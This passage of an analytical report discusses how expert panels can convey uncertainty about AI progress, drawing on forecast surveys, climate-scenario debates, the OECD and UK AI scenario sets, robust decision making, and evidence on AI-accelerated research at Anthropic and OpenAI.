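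Readers can easily misinterpret the scenario probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the monthly survey made people choose among only three futures. A 14 percent probability of rapid progress is the chance that this scenario will match reality better than the other two, even if much of it does not happen. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the survey's announcement, reports that the institute agreed to make this clearer.

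Karger and colleagues also combined the same answers in two ways. Taking the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles gave a range of 1.0 to 4.0 percent for growth up to 2030. Pooling everyone's whole distribution widened the range to 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Karger and colleagues say the medians may forecast better, while the pooled distribution shows the disagreement. Anyone quoting either range in an assessment should state which method produced it.

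### Checking a forecast: FrontierMath

The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues says that experts saw an even chance of AI scoring 55 percent on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. In July the UN panel reported a best score of 88 percent, already above the 2030 forecast.

Both figures refer to Tiers 1 to 3, the test's main set of problems. Murphy and colleagues specify these tiers in the monthly survey that produced the forecast, and the UN panel's chart has the same label. The 75 percent figure is for these problems, although the safety report calls them "undergraduate-level". The report's own technical notes put about half of them at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Neither figure covers the hardest problems, which are in a separate Tier 4.

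Since the forecast, Epoch AI has changed the test itself. On 12 June it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in these tiers and removed 5 others (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). It had earlier estimated that about one problem in twenty contained an error. The UN panel's chart ends in the spring, but its report came out after the correction and does not specify which version of the test it used. If all 128 problems had had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored 57 percent on the old version, and a score of 88 percent on the new version would equal about 50 percent on the old. Many errors probably did not affect the answer, so the true adjustment should be much smaller. Even in the extreme case, AI in early 2026 would have nearly reached the score that the experts expected for 2027. The median forecast was too slow, probably by about four years.

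The "even chance" was the middle expert's estimate. Each expert gave a score that they thought AI was as likely to exceed as to miss, and 75 percent was the middle one of those scores. Other experts had quite different expectations, and according to Murphy and colleagues, 23 percent of the experts expected a score of at least 90 percent by 2030. A report that explained their reasoning separately would have shown readers a view that turned out to be closer to what happened.

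The same thing happened on a test of competitive programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute says its experts had also underestimated progress on three older tests.

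Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results on five tests. The forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40 percent against a result of 40.7) and for a test of machine learning research. They were too high for programming (88 percent against 81) and too low for cybersecurity (62 against 82) and computer use (60 against 73). The long-range surveys had different participants, so the comparison with them is loose. But the pattern resembles that of the messaging service, whose rival curves stayed close for years before they diverged. A panel can reasonably pool one-year forecasts of test scores but should be much warier of pooling five-year forecasts.

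### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe any use?

In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities. They considered three ways to estimate the risk. Insurers count similar past cases, but there are none of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they think looks like measurement only because it is expressed as a number.

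They added that nobody can check who is good at estimating the probability of such rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred different disasters a 1 percent chance, and none happens. This would occur 37 percent of the time even if the forecaster was right, so the record is little help in distinguishing a true risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. A superforecaster's success with elections and wars, where the probabilities are seldom so small, is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small ones.

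Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can accept, and that a risk estimate is not such a reason if other well-informed people's estimates are more than a hundred times lower. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Defenders of the numbers reply that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would reliably prevent a loss of $10 trillion, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss exceeds 0.01 percent. A government that refuses it is acting as if the chance were lower. The blogger Scott Alexander argued earlier in 2024 that people who avoid numbers still use words such as "unlikely", which make the same sort of claim less clearly. He also held that a probability need not show how much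 evidence it is based on.

That last argument is sound for a person choosing a bet but weaker for a panel. Readers of an assessment want to know how much evidence there is so they can judge whether the figure is likely to change and whether research is worth funding. The two villages by the lakes, for example, had reason to act differently even though the figure was 46 percent for both.

In the 2023 exchange, weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent, which is good evidence that at least one group's method is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that both are. Yet the two figures are still useful for some decisions. Both are above the 0.01 percent needed to justify the $1 billion safeguard. A $500 billion safeguard with the same benefit would need a chance above 5 percent, and only the concerned group's figure is that high. The pooled estimate of 10 percent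 would also justify it, but the sceptics could rightly complain that averaging had simply produced the other side's conclusion.

The missed FrontierMath forecast also gives reason to put less trust in experts' estimates of catastrophic risk, because they misjudged by years how fast a test score would rise. But they expected too little progress, so the error weakens the case for low estimates that depend on slow progress. It doesn't affect low estimates that assume people will keep control even if progress is fast.

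Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems strongest against putting a single pooled probability of catastrophe in a panel's summary, because officials would quote the number without mentioning the dispute behind it. The objection has less force against printing each camp's figure with its reasons. The panel could also ask both camps for probabilities of events that could happen within a year or two, and score the answers in its next report. Over time, this would show whose model of AI progress deserves more weight, although skill at predicting AI test scores may not carry over to predicting disasters.

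## Scenarios without probabilities, and decisions that can do without them

A panel whose members cannot agree on probabilities can instead describe several scenarios and state that each could happen. People who would refuse to sign the same forecast can often sign such a statement. Governments already have two such sets of scenarios for AI, one from the OECD and one from Britain.

### What a scenario set claims

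Suppose a couple planning a garden wedding list three ways the day could go: dry, showery, or with a storm that brings down the marquee. By including the storm, they claim only that it could happen. The caterer can't tell from the list whether they think its chance is one in five or one in five hundred.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. A storm that arrives at four o'clock and snaps the left-hand pole is less probable than a storm. Taken literally, a scenario several pages long has a probability of almost zero. According to the IPCC, the climate researchers Dessai and Hulme argued in 2004 that it makes sense to call a scenario more or less likely only when it stands for a cluster of similar futures and is compared with other scenarios.

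### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, produced with six computer models. One described a world that grows rich quickly on fossil fuels, and another described a more equal world with clean technology. None included new climate policies. Climate scientists used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The previous upper value had been 3.5°C. The IPCC did not state how likely any part of the new range was.

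Stephen Schneider, who had co-written the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, objected to scenarios without probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, May 2001), he argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. He expanded on this in *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006), arguing that a politician has to weigh warming against housing, clean water and health research, and cannot do so knowing only what might happen. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would be a worse catastrophe than warming, yet few people work on preventing such an impact, because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. If scientists will not estimate the odds of each scenario, he argued, politicians will guess what the scientists think.

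Schneider was also annoyed by the description of the six main scenarios as "equally sound", which almost all the scenario writers defended at a meeting in Marrakech. He used to ask his audiences whether the egalitarian world was more probable than the fossil-fuelled one, and wrote that no more than half a dozen people out of thousands ever thought so. A show of hands at his lectures is weak evidence about the future, but it suggests that people have odds in mind. He suspected that some of the writers did not want to admit that the world they liked less was more likely. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, also counted the scenarios' normative character among the weaknesses in how the IPCC had communicated them.

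Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the scenarios' developers, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely. The IPCC later summarised the case against assigning probabilities, which was that nobody could do so reliably for social and economic trends in the late 21st century and that the climate might respond abruptly. The lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was well enough accepted to pass review.

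Other researchers supplied probabilities anyway. One group put the 90 percent range at 1.1 to 4.5°C, and Wigley and Raper put it at 1.7 to 4.9°C. Both upper limits are well below 5.8°C, but the two ranges rest on different methods. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that Wigley and Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely, so their answer depended partly on how many scenarios the modellers wrote for each kind of future.

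Schneider was right that readers would supply their own odds, but his opponents were right that nobody could defend precise probabilities for the society of 2090. Dessai and Hulme's position allows a middle course, in which a panel could say that it considers one group of futures more likely than another without saying by how much. That would have been more informative than calling all the scenarios "equally sound".

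### Four AI futures from the OECD

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published in February, sets out four scenarios. They are based on research available up to October 2025, interviews with nine technical experts and extrapolated trends in test results, and the OECD's expert group on AI futures then reviewed them. Bengio was one of the nine experts interviewed, and the 2026 safety report's writers also contributed. That report's statement that progress might plausibly slow, continue or accelerate is therefore not independent support for the OECD's scenarios.

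| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel | Rule for the length of tasks | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Does tasks of hours to days, and people check important decisions | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days |
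| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | Over a month |

*Adapted from Hobbs and colleagues. The task lengths are those at which AI succeeds half the time.*

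The historical parallels show that technologies have followed each of these paths, but not how often. Hobbs and colleagues also list reasons for and against each scenario. One reason against a stall is that even disappointing returns from bigger models would probably bring some improvement. Their reasons against acceleration include a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent, and the chance that shortages of computing power or energy would hold research back however good the AI became.

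In their chapter on plausibility, Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios, and that it is difficult to assign likelihoods to them. "Plausible" therefore means roughly "we could not rule it out", which is consistent with almost any probability. They add that the scenarios do not cover every possibility and that one can follow another. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

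The same chapter gives more information about likelihood than the executive summary does. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some experts also thought acceleration plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The summary reports that the experts agreed that no scenario could be discounted and had little confidence in their own predictions, but it leaves out which scenarios they expected. Someone who reads only the summary sees four futures with no indication of which are more likely, although the interviews had given the writers a rough ranking that they could have reported without numbers.

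### Britain's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to help departments test their policies. The report updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023. For the original set, the office picked five uncertainties about AI, such as its capability and safety, and defined two extremes for each. It eliminated the incoherent combinations from the 32 possible, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The update makes the effect on jobs a separate, sixth uncertainty.

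| Speed of AI progress | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Few firms adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain the harms |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
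| Takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and competition pushes safety aside |

*Adapted from GO-Science.*

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in what AI can do. GO-Science gives two outcomes for each of the slower speeds of AI progress. This is useful to a labour ministry because the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mostly about the effects of a given speed of progress.

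GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. But one of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and none of its five scenarios includes a stall, so it has in effect given a stall a probability close to zero. Assigning probabilities to the five scenarios would have been hard anyway, because they are not mutually exclusive and the real future may contain elements of each.

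The British scenarios assume no intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. *Global-Change Scenarios*, from the US Climate Change Science Program, shows why this matters with the example of someone who uses scenarios that assume strict emission cuts as evidence that strict cuts are unnecessary. The OECD's scenarios carry a similar risk, because Hobbs and colleagues allow that government policy might be what stalls or slows AI. A minister who reads "progress slows" as a reason not to regulate could be relying on a slowdown caused by regulation.

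### How the OECD's scenarios fared in 2026

According to GO-Science, by February 2026 the leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR. In the OECD's stall scenario, published the same month, the figure for 2030 was 4 hours. Measurement error can't explain the difference, since METR's interval for the 12-hour estimate had a lower bound of 5.3 hours.

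To compare the other scenarios with METR's results, it helps to know what the OECD meant by a day. Tasks of 2.25 hours that double in length eight times reach 576 hours, which equals the OECD's 24 days only if a day has 24 hours. Someone working eight hours a day would need 72 working days, or more than three months. The two days in the "slows" scenario are therefore probably about 48 hours of work, or six working days.

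The OECD's rules also give a rough date for each path to reach 12 hours, starting from 2.25 hours in October 2025 with a first doubling time of seven months. The accelerating path reaches it around the start of 2027, the continuing path in spring 2027, and the slowing path no earlier than that summer. Within four months of the evidence cut-off, AI was most of a year ahead of the fastest path on software tasks. Even METR's low estimate of 5.3 hours was ahead of all four paths.

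If the length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimates for the period since 2023, it passed 48 hours around the end of October 2026. AI would then have reached the "slows" scenario's 2030 level almost four years early. The date is approximate because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

AI improved as fast in mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues reported that its score on FrontierMath had risen from 2 to 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, and in July the UN panel reported a score of 88 percent. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 can still do only "some university level mathematics", but by late 2026 AI had already settled problems that had been open for decades.

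The slower scenarios fit better outside software and mathematics. Their descriptions of robots that work mainly in controlled places and AI that learns poorly on the job may still prove right for 2030. METR also found in its November update that models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. The OECD's variants allow for such uneven progress. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, systems do month-long tasks on a computer but remain very limited in the physical world.

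Overall, the "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios still fit. The stall scenario has failed as written, because it describes AI in 2030 as largely unchanged from 2025. Progress could still plateau at a higher level or slow sharply from here.

Hobbs and colleagues may have been right to call a stall plausible. If they meant that the evidence up to October 2025 did not rule it out, the claim could be correct even if no stall occurred. At least three of the four rival scenarios will fail. But the same defence works for any scenario a panel could list, so events can never show that the panel was wrong to include it. Readers learn something only if the panel also ranks the scenarios roughly by likelihood. A minister who had assumed equal odds in February would have given a quarter of the weight to a scenario that was already out of date.

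The stall scenario's wording was also fragile, because a scenario in which AI stays at the level of a particular year fails as soon as somebody releases a much better model. "Progress levels off within two years, at whatever level it has reached" could stay on the list after such a release. The OECD's task lengths made it possible to tell early that the stall scenario had failed. A panel could publish such a figure for each year, along with the result that would make it drop the scenario.

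### Starting from the policy

If a panel gives no odds, a government can still choose a policy, but it has to work in a different order. In the usual order, which Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call "predict-then-act", experts first agree on probabilities, and then analysts rank the policies by their expected results. Lempert and colleagues prefer to start with the policies and ask where each would fail. One version of this, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures:

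1. Analysts list the strategies that a government might adopt.
2. A computer works out the result of each strategy in a large number of possible futures. Each future combines one guess about how the world works with one choice of strategy.
3. The analysts take a promising strategy, separate the futures in which it does well from those in which it does badly, and look for what the bad ones have in common.
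4. They look for cheap changes that would protect the strategy in those futures.
5. They report the dangers that remain, and how probable those would have to be before a different strategy became the better choice.

Predict-then-act and robust decision making can use the same simulations, in which an analyst runs a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Under predict-then-act, she reports how often each result occurred, which is informative only if the inputs came up as often as they would in reality. In robust decision making, she can ignore the frequencies and look for the conditions under which the strategy fails.

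Lempert and colleagues describe an earlier study of emission cuts in which the best near-term policy depended mainly on two probabilities, that of drastic damage and that of large swings in the climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties. The study plotted these two probabilities against each other and marked the area in which one policy remained a good choice. Readers who disagreed about the exact probabilities could still agree on that policy if their estimates all fell within the area.

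Nakicenovic, who argued in 2001 against guessing the most likely scenario, co-wrote the 2004 essay with three others. They object to treating a distribution as a fact about the future when it may be only a convenient summary of many model runs, though they do not reject probabilities. They also warn that decision-makers tend to believe the probabilities that suit their values and priorities.

### Three policies and two futures

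An invented example shows how this could work for AI. A government can wait, introduce rules in stages as AI reaches agreed levels of ability, or impose strict rules now. Each policy has one payoff if progress slows and another if it accelerates, both on an arbitrary scale.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress accelerates | Regret if it slows | Regret if it accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
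| Wait | 10 | −100 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Staged rules | 6 | −20 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Strict rules now | −10 | −5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

*Invented figures.*

Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. If progress slows, waiting has the best payoff, 10, so staged rules have a regret of 4. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is staged rules, and choosing it requires no probabilities.

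The government can also calculate how much the probability matters. If p is the probability that progress accelerates, the expected payoffs are

- wait: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- staged rules: 6(1 − p) − 20p = 6 − 26p
- strict rules: −10(1 − p) − 5p = −10 + 5p.

Staged rules beat waiting when 84p is more than 4, or p is above about 5 percent. They beat strict rules when 31p is less than 16, or p is below about 52 percent. A panel member who puts the chance of acceleration at 8 percent and one who puts it at 45 percent would both choose staged rules. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress 14 percent on average, which is well within this range. The members do not have to agree on one probability, and only those below about 5 percent or above about 52 percent have a reason to object to staged rules.

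Other cautious decision rules can lead to a different choice. A government that looks only at the worst possible payoff would choose strict rules, because their payoff is never below −10. Under Hill's decision rule, which requires more confidence as the stakes rise, a cautious government would choose staged rules if its range for p were 10 to 40 percent, and strict rules if the range were 0 to 100 percent.

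### Judgements hidden in the table

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, which somebody had to choose. If staged rules arrive too late to do much good, so that their payoff under acceleration is −60 instead of −20, they are the best choice only when p is between about 9 and 23 percent. Their largest regret is then 55, so the minimax regret rule selects strict rules. The dispute is now about whether a government can act quickly enough once it sees the signs of acceleration, rather than how likely acceleration is. This may be an easier question, since officials know how long their own laws take to pass. But the time horizon for software tasks grew about fivefold in four months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

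The payoffs also reflect value judgments. People who would lose their jobs under rapid progress would fill in the table differently from people who own shares in AI companies. Panels that must stay neutral on policy could describe what each measure would do in each future and leave the payoffs to governments.

The result also depends on which policies are listed. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development, with a payoff of −60 if progress slows and 10 if it would have accelerated. The best payoff under acceleration is now 10, so the largest regret for staged rules rises to 30, while for strict rules it stays at 20. The halt has a largest regret of 70. Minimax regret now selects strict rules, although the only change was to add an option that it does not select. Staged rules still have the highest expected payoff for probabilities from 5 to 52 percent. A panel would therefore do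 better to publish that range than the regrets.

Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts make such choices, and that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. They defend it because they think it encourages better questions. An analyst who has to produce a probability is tempted to understate the uncertainty, whereas reviewers of a supposedly robust policy ask whether the analyst left out a plausible model, value or alternative policy that would make it fail. For the table above, a reviewer might ask about a future in which AI advances quickly but does little harm. Lempert and colleagues still think predict-then-act is more useful where scientists understand a problem well enough to set its limits, or where there are few ways to hedge.

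Schneider's main objection was that readers will assign probabilities anyway, and the evidence supports him. Ho and colleagues write that users of emissions scenarios sometimes pick a few or treat them all as equally likely. In the first of three studies, they divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked 44 experts who built or used such scenarios to judge, for each of the 15 pairs of ranges, how much more likely one was than the other. They then worked out each expert's probabilities from these judgments. The experts differed widely, but they clearly did not think all the ranges equally likely.

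For AI, a reader who assumes that scenarios are equally likely would infer a 25 percent chance of acceleration from the OECD's four scenarios and 20 percent from Britain's five, though neither set was meant to give probabilities. With the two futures in the table, the same assumption gives 50 percent, just below the point at which strict rules become the better choice. Leaving out the odds does not prevent this, but printing the thresholds helps. A minister who knows that staged rules are best when the chance of acceleration is between 5 and 52 percent can check whether a private guess falls in that range, and how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

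British officials have begun to use scenarios in roughly this way. GO-Science advises departments to test how a policy would perform in each of its five scenarios and how they might have to adapt it. This test is a simplified version of the third and fourth steps of robust decision making, without a simulation of thousands of futures. GO-Science reports that departments across government used its earlier set of scenarios. A full analysis would need a model of how rules for AI companies prevent harm, and the experts disagree about that too.

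## One disputed AI question under every scheme

A panel could try every scheme on the question of whether AI that does AI research will sharply accelerate AI progress, because the people who disagree about it have different models of how research works and the evidence changes from week to week.

### What forecasters expected

Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts of the chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20 percent and superforecasters at 8 percent. The figure was 18 percent if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects.

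Nobody can check such a forecast without a definition of "a year of progress". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it using "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model with algorithms from the older model's time. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same results, effective compute grew fourfold.

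In February, Bengio and colleagues listed the effect of AI on its own development among the main evidence gaps. They did not know how much human oversight the work would need, or whether slow, large experiments would hold it back. The contributors' differing views help to explain why the group wrote only that acceleration was "plausible". They included Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, and Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who reject the model of progress behind most forecasts of it.

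### Three models of the process

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. If these effects are strong enough, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even when the company buys no extra chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

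Other people expect computing power to set the pace, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests need chips and time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times as much labour, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. On a stricter view, labour and computing power are like the wheels and frames of bicycles. A factory that is short of frames makes no more bicycles by buying wheels, and a laboratory that is short of chips would gain nothing from more AI researchers.

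Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster. Figures from Bengio and colleagues suggest how much the pace varies. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before widespread use.

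This third view is partly an answer to a different question. Someone can believe both that the feedback loop could speed up AI research enormously and that hospitals will change slowly. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt the usual evidence for the loop. Most tests of automated research use tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the trial with better models.

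An invented example shows how long the models can look alike. Suppose research already runs at twice its old speed. It might stay there because computing power allows no more, or it might fall back because the gain came from a single improvement. In a feedback loop, suppose instead that the speed doubles again each time research makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. If s is the progress, measured in years of research at the old speed, and t is the time in years, then ds/dt = 2·2^(s/2), which gives s = −2·log₂(1 − 0.693t).

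| Time from now | Feedback loop | Speed stays doubled | Speed falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 months | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 18 months | no finite value | 3.0 | 1.5 |

*Progress in years at the old pace. Invented figures.*

Over the first six months, the feedback loop averages 2.5 times the old speed and the steady case averages 2 times, a difference smaller than the error in the best published measurement. Progress that would have taken six years at the old speed takes about 15 months with the loop and three years in the steady case. A permanent doubling of research speed would therefore count as a "no" to the forecasters' question, although Davidson thinks a speed-up of two to three times is already more than people can handle.

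### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

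The public part of METR's case centres on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Including unreleased models, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the errors in the models' scores. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

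The comparison period also matters because Anthropic may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. With models from all developers included, METR estimated a factor of 1.4. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

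METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up is much weaker. Staff had told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, with good reason. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which programmers felt faster with AI but took 19 percent longer. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing. Even if staff were 12 times faster, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of only 3.9 times when computing power is fixed.

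METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection is about computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below half. The formula shows roughly why. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

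The dispute affects what anyone can conclude about the loop. Davidson argues that a doubling from extra labour, without extra growth in computing power, rules out the strictest bottleneck models. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the doubling rules out much less. Davidson thinks computing power could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He concludes that an ever-faster loop "could go either way".

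The evidence that might decide between them is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. The hidden evidence may not be conclusive, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

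### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It reports how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and follow instructions. A model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the perplexity.

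*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI code kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Only the few models released since February determine the faster rate.

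A sudden improvement is consistent with the feedback loop, but also with OpenAI having fixed an earlier mistake. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. It may then have solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. If so, the fast fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

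Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve but warned against using loss alone as a limit, because it misses reinforcement learning and companies could manipulate it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), broader indices of capability do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

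Earlier test results are mixed as well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. On its other measures, the speed-up began when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. People invented that technique, so progress can accelerate without help from AI systems that do research.

### The finding in six forms

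On the IPCC's scale, a panel could write that AI is "unlikely" to compress six years of progress into two. "Unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33 percent, so it fits both groups of forecasters. Their average is 14 percent, which American intelligence analysts would call "very unlikely". The term would let officials compare this risk with others, but it wouldn't show them that the groups differed or that the forecasts predate the evidence from Anthropic. The IPCC's guidance would also advise against giving a probability, since scientists understand the process so poorly.

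Words tied to thresholds can also mislead when an estimate falls just short of one. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. "About two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

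To use confidence grades, a panel should first split the finding. It could say with high confidence that Anthropic's models now improve faster on well-specified tasks, since even the lowest of METR's estimates is above 1. It might assign medium confidence to the claim that the pace has about doubled, and low confidence to the claim that AI caused most of the change. Whether the change will compound is a question with medium evidence and low agreement, a combination for which the IPCC gives no instruction. The grades separate the well-supported parts of the finding from the weak ones, but a reader learns nothing from them about feedback loops or chips. The panel would also struggle to write the traceable account that the IPCC requires, because it could not see the evidence that METR relied on most.

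A pedigree table grades the numbers one at a time.

| Number | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's loss falls 7.1 times as fast | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Staff are 12 times faster with AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

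*Illustrative scores, with no expert workshop behind them.*

The factor of 7.1 looks like the most precise change, but it relies on a poor proxy for general ability. The 80 percent figure is the first one to improve, because it is weak and the argument about the loop depends on it. Nobody has measured the strength of the loop, and the table has no row for it, so an official could study all four rows without learning that the loop is under debate.

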